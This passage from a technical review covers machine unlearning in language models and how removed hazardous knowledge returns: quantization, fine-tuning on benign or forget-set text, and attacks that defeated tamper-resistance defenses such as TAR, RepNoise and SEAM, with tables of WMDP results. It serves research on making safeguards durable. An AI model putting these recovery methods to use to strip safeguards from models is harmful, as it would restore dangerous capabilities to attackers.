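K-FADE, which McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, brings the mathematics of second-order pruning to unlearning. Optimal Brain Surgeon finds the change that sets one weight to zero with the least rise in error. K-FADE finds the change that raises the forget-set loss the most for a given disturbance of the model's output on the retain set. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, that disturbance is approximately

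$$\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^T G\,\delta$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that here measures how sharply the output on retained text shifts as weights change, singly and in pairs. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget-set loss, the best change is proportional to $G^{-1}g$. Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula has the same form, with $H^{-1}e_q$ in place of $G^{-1}g$.

The earlier example of two weights that back each other up shows the benefit. Its matrix $G$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1.8 off it. If only the first weight affects the forget set, then $g = (1, 0)$ and the formula gives a change of $(2.63, -2.37)$. The second weight decreases to compensate for the increase in the first, and the disturbance to retained text is 1.3. Raising only the first weight by 2.63 would have the same effect on the forget set but disturb retained text by 6.9.

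For a large model, $G$ is far too big to store, so K-FADE treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its part of $G$ from two much smaller tables. One records how the layer's inputs vary together and is essentially the matrix SparseGPT uses. The other records how the gradients at the layer's outputs vary together, which adds information about the rest of the model that SparseGPT leaves out. When McKinney and colleagues kept only the diagonal of $G$, as Optimal Brain Damage does with the Hessian, the model could still forget but lost much more of its general ability.

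The table compares K-FADE with RMU and ELM on Zephyr-7B. ELM trains a model to answer hazardous questions with harmless text. The last column shows how far each method shifted the model's output probabilities on 30,000 ordinary instructions.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Shift on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
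| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

K-FADE made the model forget as much as the other methods did, and changed its ordinary answers about half as much as RMU did. The side effects were mostly in subjects close to the unlearned material, such as cell biology and genetics, where the model sometimes wrote gibberish.

This precision did little to make the removal permanent. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the model had regained nearly all its performance on WMDP biology. K-FADE resisted relearning better than RMU and ELM when the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia, but not when it came from biology papers. McKinney and colleagues say the method doesn't defend open-weight models.

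They did find a remedy that takes little compute, for companies that keep control of the weights. The company saves the difference between the unlearned and original weights and adds it again after each round of fine-tuning. This lowered the WMDP score again even in models fine-tuned on the forget set. The same change to the same weights still worked, which suggests that the knowledge hadn't moved. In the pruning experiment by Lo and colleagues, by contrast, the concept of a place reappeared in different layers.

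### Four explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the return of unlearned knowledge. They aren't mutually exclusive, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should restore the knowledge | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning barely moved the weights | Anything that erases small differences, such as rounding | Knowledge returns after large changes too |
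| The unlearned model sits on a steep slope | Almost any small push | Some texts work much better than others |
| The forgotten facts share components with each other or with permitted knowledge | Training on text that uses the same components | Unrelated text works just as well |
| Fine-tuning teaches the material afresh | Text that contains or implies the answers | A model that never knew the facts doesn't improve |

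### Small weight changes

Companies often quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can reverse unlearning without any training. They tested variants of gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before quantization and 83% after rounding to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values per weight. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

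The explanation is simple arithmetic. With $N$ bits, the spacing between allowed values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max \lvert w \rvert}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 200, the spacing between quantized values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, which erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so they remain distinct. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise explains that a change smaller than half the spacing is likely to vanish. Unlearning makes many changes this small because researchers use small training steps and a retain term to protect the rest of the model.

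Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by making larger changes to selected parts of the model. One version had scored 23.8 out of 100 for reproducing Harry Potter text word for word, and rounding had raised this to 75.6. With the larger changes, it scored 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after. This is good evidence that unlearning fails under rounding because the changes are small. However, the larger changes also caused another version to lose all ability to answer a set of ordinary factual questions.

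But small changes can't fully explain why fine-tuning works. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models successive unlearning requests until performance collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. Rounding the weights, clever prompts and worked examples no longer restored performance, but fine-tuning still did for many of these models.

Research on pruning supports the same explanation. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which is as large a change as most unlearning methods make to it, yet pruned networks still recover. Pruning also suggests that compression could undo unlearning. Rounding weights to 4 bits sets the smallest ones to zero, much as magnitude pruning does. Engineers judge compression by how well it preserves a model's general abilities, and a method that passes that test may preserve the original knowledge while erasing the small changes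 that hid it.

### A steep slope back

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, explain relearning by the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the unlearning objective, which is low when the model has forgotten. They model relearning as a push $\delta$ of limited size $\rho$ in the worst possible direction:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \ell(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta) \rVert$$

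The more steeply the loss changes around the unlearned weights, the more of the capability a small weight change can restore. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO resumed giving harmful answers after a single pass through 20 to 60 examples from the forget set. Training the model so that the loss around its weights was flatter consistently made unlearning harder to reverse, which is fairly direct evidence that steepness matters. Researchers often say the unlearned model sits in a "sharp minimum", a term that can't be literally true of gradient ascent because its objective has no minimum.

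If the slope were steep in every direction, any text would restore the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this when it repeated an earlier experiment in which text about Harry Potter had restored forgotten trivia about the books better than meaningless filler had. The earlier experiment had given larger datasets more training steps. With equal steps, and counting each dataset's best result, the filler worked about as well as the Harry Potter text.

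More often, the choice of text makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues found that the forget set restored knowledge faster than retained or unrelated text did. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than fine-tuning on biology papers. This is consistent with the formula, which describes only the worst direction. A model has billions of weights, so a push in an arbitrary direction will usually have almost no component along the steepest one. Steepness therefore explains why a small push can be enough, but not why harmless text so often pushes the weights in a direction that restores the knowledge.

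The loss is steep around both a freshly pruned network and an unlearned model. Fine-tuning can move the unlearned model straight back to its original weights, but it can't do this for the pruned network, whose deleted weights are held at zero.

### Shared components

One version of this explanation is that hazardous virology uses the same internal features as ordinary biology, so training on ordinary biology may repair both. The superposition and circuit studies make this plausible, and it fits Łucki and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on retain-set examples.

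Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on the years of some unlearned events restored the years of others, even though the events were unconnected. Shared storage doesn't explain this well, because the facts have little in common, but they all went through the same unlearning. If unlearning adds one block that covers the whole forget set, weakening it for some facts weakens it for all of them. For RMU, the block seems to be close to a single direction of activity at each layer, since removing that direction restored the full score.

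Results from Yoon and colleagues suggest what triggers the block. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names by training it on either other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or questions asking for the full names of different authors. In one comparison after unlearning with gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the names even after long training, while the full-name questions about different authors restored them within a few steps. Training on those full-name questions also changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

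The model had apparently learned to fail on a type of sentence more than on a set of people. Yoon and colleagues reduced relearning by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern on WMDP, where relearning usually took fewer examples if they had the same format as the unlearning data. Hu and colleagues' experiment with missing book titles can't separate the effects of topic and wording, because its retraining questions matched the forgotten ones in both.

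*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theory of how fine-tuning could bring back deleted knowledge. Training on related text can affect the version of the model's behavior that contains the knowledge more strongly than the version that lacks it, even if the text includes none of the deleted samples. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, which leaves out most hazardous knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from toxic language that also suggests unlearning blocks harmful content rather than removing it. Simple classifiers can still detect such content in a model's internal activity after methods like NPO have changed its output.

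The closest parallel in the pruning literature is the counterweight, a component that cancels part of what another adds. Unlearning seems to train a very strong counterweight. A pruned network can recover only if it has spare or reusable parts, but a model with a counterweight recovers once the counterweight is lost, because the parts that held the knowledge still work. Since this recovery doesn't require redundancy, knowing how redundant a network is does little to predict how fast an unlearned skill will return. Redundancy would matter again if someone deleted the knowledge itself.

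### Learning the material afresh

Of the three routes to recovery in pruned networks, fresh learning is the only one that would not mean unlearning had failed, and it does happen. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently contained patterns that revealed answers. An unlearned model could improve for the same reason, and a researcher without this control would conclude that unlearning had failed.

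As a control, Deeb and Roger invented names with random birth years and retrained a model on four-fifths of the list. The model had not seen any of these facts before, and its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, not far above guessing. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a similar comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues in image models. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored accuracy on the forgotten images after most unlearning methods, but not in a model trained from the start without those images.

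Liu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for pruned networks, where fresh learning was a serious alternative explanation. In unlearning, fresh learning is a less plausible explanation when the retraining text is short and contains none of the answers, but it is still plausible when researchers retrain on the forget set itself, as Xu and colleagues did in many of their tests.

### Knowledge that did not return

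In a few experiments, the knowledge did not return. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning, unlearned them and applied their test. RMU failed again, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the years, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 26%, and the 31.2% score of the model that had never seen them would give about 32%. So these two methods may have removed the birth years almost completely.

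The likely reason is that facts added by fine-tuning sit in shallow, recent changes to the weights, which are easy to reverse. Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from the original training. An unlearning method that succeeds on invented birthdays, or on TOFU, which consists entirely of invented authors, may therefore fail on virology. Even fine-tuned facts can return, depending on the unlearning method. In a separate test, Deeb and Roger stored birth dates in the first half of a model's layers and unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those dates fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

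Xu and colleagues also produced lasting losses, but usually by damaging the whole model beyond repair, so performance on the retain set stayed low too. They report one case of forgetting that was both targeted and seemingly irreversible. However, they limited the retraining data to the size of the forget set, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use as much data as they can find.

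## Can a trained model be made to resist having a skill restored?

Developers can make a removed skill harder to restore, but none of the methods below reliably stops someone who has the weights and can choose how to fine-tune them. The best results so far come from removing narrow facts listed in advance while barely disturbing the rest of the model. Methods meant to make the whole model resist retraining have done well in their original tests, but some have failed when other researchers changed those tests slightly.

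The methods address different causes of recovery. Some train the model against simulated attacks, some avoid damaging the shared components that fine-tuning repairs, some move the weights far from their original values, and one tries to prevent a model from learning a skill it has never had.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Ordinary unlearning measures its loss only before any attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained on the loss after an attack instead. Their method, TAR, minimizes

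$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights that results from fine-tuning $\theta$ to restore the hazardous knowledge. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the model still lacks that knowledge after the attack, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. Training has five steps:

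1. Unlearn the hazardous text by pushing the model's activity on it toward random directions, much as RMU does.
2. In the inner loop, copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Compute $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the attacked copy and find the change to its weights that would lower it.
4. In the outer loop, discard the copy and apply that change to the weights from before the attack, along with a change that protects ordinary skills.
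5. Repeat from step 2, 750 times in all.

Step 4 of TAR is a shortcut based on the assumption that a change that would help the attacked copy also helps the starting weights. An exact calculation would trace how a change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which would take a great deal of computation.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss as high as possible. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered. They then rewarded high entropy instead, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability over many tokens.

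The researchers protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then attacked it by fine-tuning it in 24 to 26 different ways per subject, usually for 500 steps. The table gives WMDP accuracy averaged over those attacks. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Original | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | Other subjects, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
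| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept the scores near the 25% expected from guessing, while RMU lost most of its effect. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, compared with less than two for RMU. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

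SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A small training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_b \cdot g_h$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in roughly opposite directions, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. However, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that someone with the weights could still extract harmful knowledge left in models protected by TAR or SEAM.

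### What happened when the tests changed

An average over 26 attacks is a poor guide to the worst one, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that many of the attacks in TAR's evaluation were also similar. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings.

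Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each with the original code, varying only the randomness. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought WMDP biology accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated runs, each attack's highest accuracy was above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but came from runs that happened to go well for the defense.

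Fine-tuning on permitted biology text also restored most of the score, which is strong evidence that TAR had left the hazardous knowledge in the weights. In an earlier release of the TAR model, the score rose even without fine-tuning, from about 25% on the standard test to more than 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions and graded the model's written answers. A later release fixed this, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

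TAR made some attacks less reliable. Qi and colleagues traced this to extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which probably threw the weights far off course. Attacks consistently got past the defense when training stayed stable. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid protection that works only in the first few steps, but the finished model still seems to have depended on that kind of protection.

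RepNoise, which pushes a model's activity on harmful questions toward noise, had similar problems. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But Qi and colleagues largely restored the harmful answers by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

They recommend that developers claim resistance only to specified kinds of attack, and compare this to how safes are rated. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, measures a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so it can show how quickly a safeguard fails.

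### Removing only what is specific to a fact

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that unlearning fails because it mostly damages general concepts. For example, a model might become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has forgotten the fact, or because it has forgotten what a capital is. In that second case, fine-tuning on almost any related text would repair the general concept, and the fact would return with it.

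The reason is visible in how training changes a weight matrix. For one token, the change is proportional to

$$g\,a^T$$

where $a$ is the activity entering the layer and $g$ is the gradient at its output. The effect on some other input $a'$ is proportional to $a \cdot a'$, so inputs with similar activity suffer similar damage.

Suppose the activity is $(3, 1, 0)$ for the sentence about France and $(3, 0, 1)$ for the same sentence about Spain. The 3 represents what the sentences share. Unlearning the French capital has an effect of $9 + 1 = 10$ on France and 9 on Spain, so it damages the Spanish fact 90% as much. If we remove the shared part first, the update uses $(0, 1, 0)$ and has an effect of 1 on France and 0 on Spain. In a language model with 1 billion weights, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning the fact about Paris disrupted the fact about Madrid 84% as strongly.

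CIR removes the shared part as follows:

1. Run the forget text through the model and record $a$ and $g$ at its feed-forward layers.
2. Find the directions that are common across the text. These are the average, plus the directions in which the values vary most, called principal components.
3. Subtract the parts of $a$ and $g$ that lie along these directions.
4. Update the weights using what is left, and recalculate the common directions after each pass through the text.
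5. Stop when the loss on general text has risen by 0.1%.

Sondej and Yang first tried a method closer to pruning, leaving individual weights out of the update if they seemed to matter to other facts. Much of the damage to those facts remained. In one example, the disruption to another fact was 33% as large as the intended effect, and leaving out whole rows and columns of the weight matrix cut this to 5%. Removing directions worked even better, which they attribute to superposition, since a single row or column can carry several features.

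The strict limit in step 5 comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually undid only the forgetting that happened after the loss on permitted text had risen by more than 0.1%. Sondej and Yang found that threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so the exact figure may not apply to other models.

### Changing minor components

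Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a related explanation. A model's activity varies a great deal along a few dominant directions and only a little along thousands of minor ones. They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. By their approximate theory, the share of the change along direction $k$ that fine-tuning reverses is

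$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activity along that direction, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, 95% of the change is reversed. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it is 3%, and reversing 95% would take 100 times as many steps.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activity before computing the unlearning loss. CIR removes them later, when calculating the weight update, so the two methods can be combined.

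Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker retrains the model on 80% of the unlearned facts and the model is scored on the other 20%. "Output breaking", the loss that Sondej and Yang used with CIR, trains the model so that the output of its feed-forward layers on forget text differs as much as possible from the original.

| Method | Biology, before and after attack | Cybersecurity, before and after attack | MMLU after unlearning (biology, cybersecurity) |
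|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0%, – | 57.6%, – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7%, 49.8% | 28.7%, 54.6% | 45.5%, 52.8% |
| Output breaking | 29.9%, 58.8% | 27.3%, 55.8% | 58.7%, 61.8% |
| Output breaking and CIR | 22.1%, 29.7% | 20.2%, 37.2% | 64.8%, 65.0% |
| Output breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8%, 26.4% | 25.9%, 31.6% | 64.5%, 64.7% |

These are the best results in this section, because the facts mostly stayed gone and MMLU fell by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR lowered scores after the attack by another 3 to 6 points, but MCU did little without CIR, lowering RMU's cybersecurity score after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. A control supports the explanation, since removing the same number of middling or random directions on the cybersecurity questions left the score at about 37%, no better than CIR alone. But MCU is sensitive to its settings. When Xiao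 and colleagues removed two directions instead of eight on the biology questions, the score after the attack was 36.7%, higher than without MCU.

The test assumes the attacker doesn't have the missing facts, so it measures whether traces of them remain, not how hard it would be to teach them again. The experiments covered only a few hundred facts, which the researchers had written out in short sentences. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and note that a public list of them would itself be dangerous. Unlearning might also have to cover several languages. In their measurements of ordinary unlearning, an update against an English sentence about Paris affected the German version 54% as strongly and the Portuguese version only 4%.

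CIR is also designed to remove knowledge. It treats anything common in the text as irrelevant, which is reasonable when the target is an obscure fact about a virus. But a tendency such as deceptiveness may depend on representations that are common in all kinds of text, and CIR would leave those unchanged.

### Moving the weights far from where they were

If unlearning leaves the weights close to their original values, fine-tuning has to move them only a short distance to restore the skill. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), using the image classifiers described earlier. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised the classifiers' accuracy on forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%.

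Two measurements let Siddiqui and colleagues predict how well a model would resist relearning. The first was the distance between its original and unlearned weights. The second was whether the two sets of weights were linearly connected, meaning that error stays low along the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues used this same property to study lottery tickets. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed unlearning methods around the two measurements, and the resulting models resisted relearning better than those produced by earlier methods.

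Distance alone is a poor guide, because adding random noise to every weight also moves a model a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose a score that depends on which weights changed. Like Wanda, it combines the size of a weight $W_{ij}$ with the size of its input, which is $x_j^f$ on the forget set and $x_j^r$ on the retain set:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}, \qquad \text{score} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

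$D$ holds the squared change in each weight, and the cosine measures how closely two patterns match. The score is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more to the forget set. In 30 unlearned models with 1 or 3 billion weights, the score's rank correlation with the amount of relearning was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect prediction, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models produced by Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance.

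The score mainly distinguishes pruned models from models that unlearned a skill through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models all score close to zero, so the score is much less useful for ranking them. The result may therefore be more informative about pruning than about the score.

Pruning might last longer because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to its input $x_j$, so fine-tuning barely moves the weight if that input is near zero on the attacker's text. Deleting weights whose inputs are active only on hazardous text should therefore hold up against fine-tuning on permitted text, but less well if the attacker has hazardous text.

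Chen and colleagues built a pruning method on this idea, called forget-retain pruning (FRP). They compared it with RMU and with Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning by applying each method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and then fine-tuning the unlearned models on permitted text.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity before attack | After attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
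| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

Pochinkov and Schoots had hypothesized that pruning removes behavior rather than hiding it, but had not tested this by retraining. Here, neither pruned model regained any of what it had lost, but neither had lost much. After FRP, the model kept more than half of its original margin above guessing, and the MMLU score still fell by 12 points.

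FRP also did well when the attacker had some of the forgotten material. Chen and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights on both forgotten and retained questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answers the model could reproduce, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.76 with RMU and from 0.07 to 0.15 with FRP. The pruned model was again much worse at everything else, with a general score of 0.50 compared with 0.66 for a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Some of its resistance may be because a damaged model has difficulty learning anything.

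### Blocking a skill the model has not learned

The other methods start with a model that has the hazardous knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, also try to prevent a model from learning something new. They target gates, units in the feed-forward layers that control how much of a signal passes through. If $u$ is the input to a gate and $h$ is the activity entering the layer, the gradient for the gate's weights is

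$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the gate's response and $c$ depends on the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 when $u = 0$, about −0.03 when $u = -5$ and about −0.0004 when $u = -10$. A gate with a strongly negative input therefore learns very slowly. The method has three stages:

1. Expose. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject.
2. Localize. Find the gates whose inputs rose most during that fine-tuning, then discard the copy.
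3. Seal. Starting again from the original weights, train the model so that those gates receive strongly negative inputs on forbidden text. At the same time, suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary skills.

The protected version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP biology after fine-tuning on hazardous text, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model. On cybersecurity, the scores were 30.2% and 43.8%. All the protected models in this comparison kept at least 95% of their original general ability.

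But the improvement over older methods was tiny. An RMU model scored 34.8% on biology in the same test, even though ten examples had restored most of an RMU model's knowledge in Łucki and colleagues' experiments. The attack was evidently too mild to show which methods would keep the knowledge from being restored.

To test prevention, Li and colleagues used TOFU authors that the models had never encountered. The developer and the attacker had different questions about the same authors. Sealing helped some smaller models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest score for reproducing the attacker's answers fell from 50.1% to 27.9%, counting only attacks that left the model at least 90% as capable as before. But sealing did not help Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, which scored 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without it after five passes through the attacker's data. Sealing cut that model's score, to 45.1%,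 only when the developer had trained on exactly the data the attacker would use.

Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. After two passes through harmless data, three sealed models had almost the same loss as unprotected ones.

### Making a model untrainable in one direction only

Researchers who prune for efficiency want the network to stay easy to train, and dynamical isometry is one way to achieve this. Tamper resistance requires a network that is hard to train on one subject but as easy to train as before on all others.

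It is easy to make a network hard to train if it doesn't have to stay useful. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) includes a step that repeatedly blends the trained weights with new random ones. This is meant to raise the network's condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which it stretches its inputs. With perfect dynamical isometry, this ratio is 1. When it is large, training steps small enough for the most sensitive direction are far too small for the least sensitive one. For example, if the curvatures in two directions are 100 and 1, the step size must be below 0.02 for training to stay stable, so each step removes less than 2% of the remaining error in the direction with curvature 1. But blending in enough random weights would erase everything the model knows, so other parts of the training have to protect the permitted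 skills.

Overlap between subjects limits how selectively a model can be made to resist relearning. Learning virology uses some of the same components as learning medicine, so blocking those components impairs both, but an attacker can use them to restore the virology if they are left alone. CIR avoids this problem by leaving the shared components intact and changing only what is specific to a fact. This works for isolated facts, but it is less clear that it could work for a skill such as planning an experiment, which may consist almost entirely of shared components.

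Redundancy is a separate obstacle, and it matters more for preventing new learning than for removing old facts. If CIR had left many hidden copies of each fact, retraining on related facts should have revealed some of them, but it revealed few. A model needs only spare capacity to learn something new, however, and pruning research shows that large networks have plenty. Li and colleagues identified the 10% of feed-forward channels that seemed most important for learning about the new authors and blocked all learning through them. The model still learned about three-quarters as much as before. Blocking the same number of random channels reduced learning even less.

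A trained model can probably be made to resist someone trying to recover particular facts they don't already have, but there is little evidence that it can be made to resist someone who has those facts and teaches them to it.

It is also unclear how any of this changes with model size. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion weights, and sealing failed on the largest model its developers tried. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that no one has rigorously studied how the number of fine-tuning steps needed to defeat a safeguard scales with model size. It estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, probably cost about $200. Each step costs more in a larger model, but if larger models need fewer steps, restoring a skill could stay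 cheap.

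## Does it work better to keep the skill out, or apart, during training?

On the evidence so far, keeping the skill out or apart during training works better than removing it afterward. Developers can leave hazardous text out of the training data, confine what the model learns from it to weights they later delete, or train a new model to copy one that has unlearned it. In tests on models with up to 6.9 billion weights, these approaches made relearning much slower than ordinary unlearning did, and often about as slow as in a model that never saw the material. But even a model that never saw the material can still be taught it, and a 2026 challenge to the best-known result shows that relearning speed depends partly on something other than what the model knows.

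### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models saw all the data. Others saw only what passed a filter:

1. A language model lists technical terms from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two and stay in.
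3. A small classifier, trained partly on papers that experts had labeled, reads the rest and rejects those that look hazardous.

The strictest version skips the third step and discards every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version applies the classifier only in the short final stage of training, which uses more instructional and specialized text. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

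The researchers adjusted the WMDP questions because some are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology section. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | Unfiltered | Keywords only | Keywords, with classifier in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
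| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

When each answer was rated separately, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. When the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The remaining margin could come from biology knowledge that the filter permitted or from guessing strategies that the adjustments missed.

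To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of WMDP's hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides hazardous knowledge and filtered models have little of it to uncover.

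The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 can usually run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and material on real weapons might be even harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added these versions to the final stage of training. This did not clearly help, and it often raised WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

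Filtering seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing behavior. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The paper hypothesizes that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge.

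### Confining a skill to removable weights

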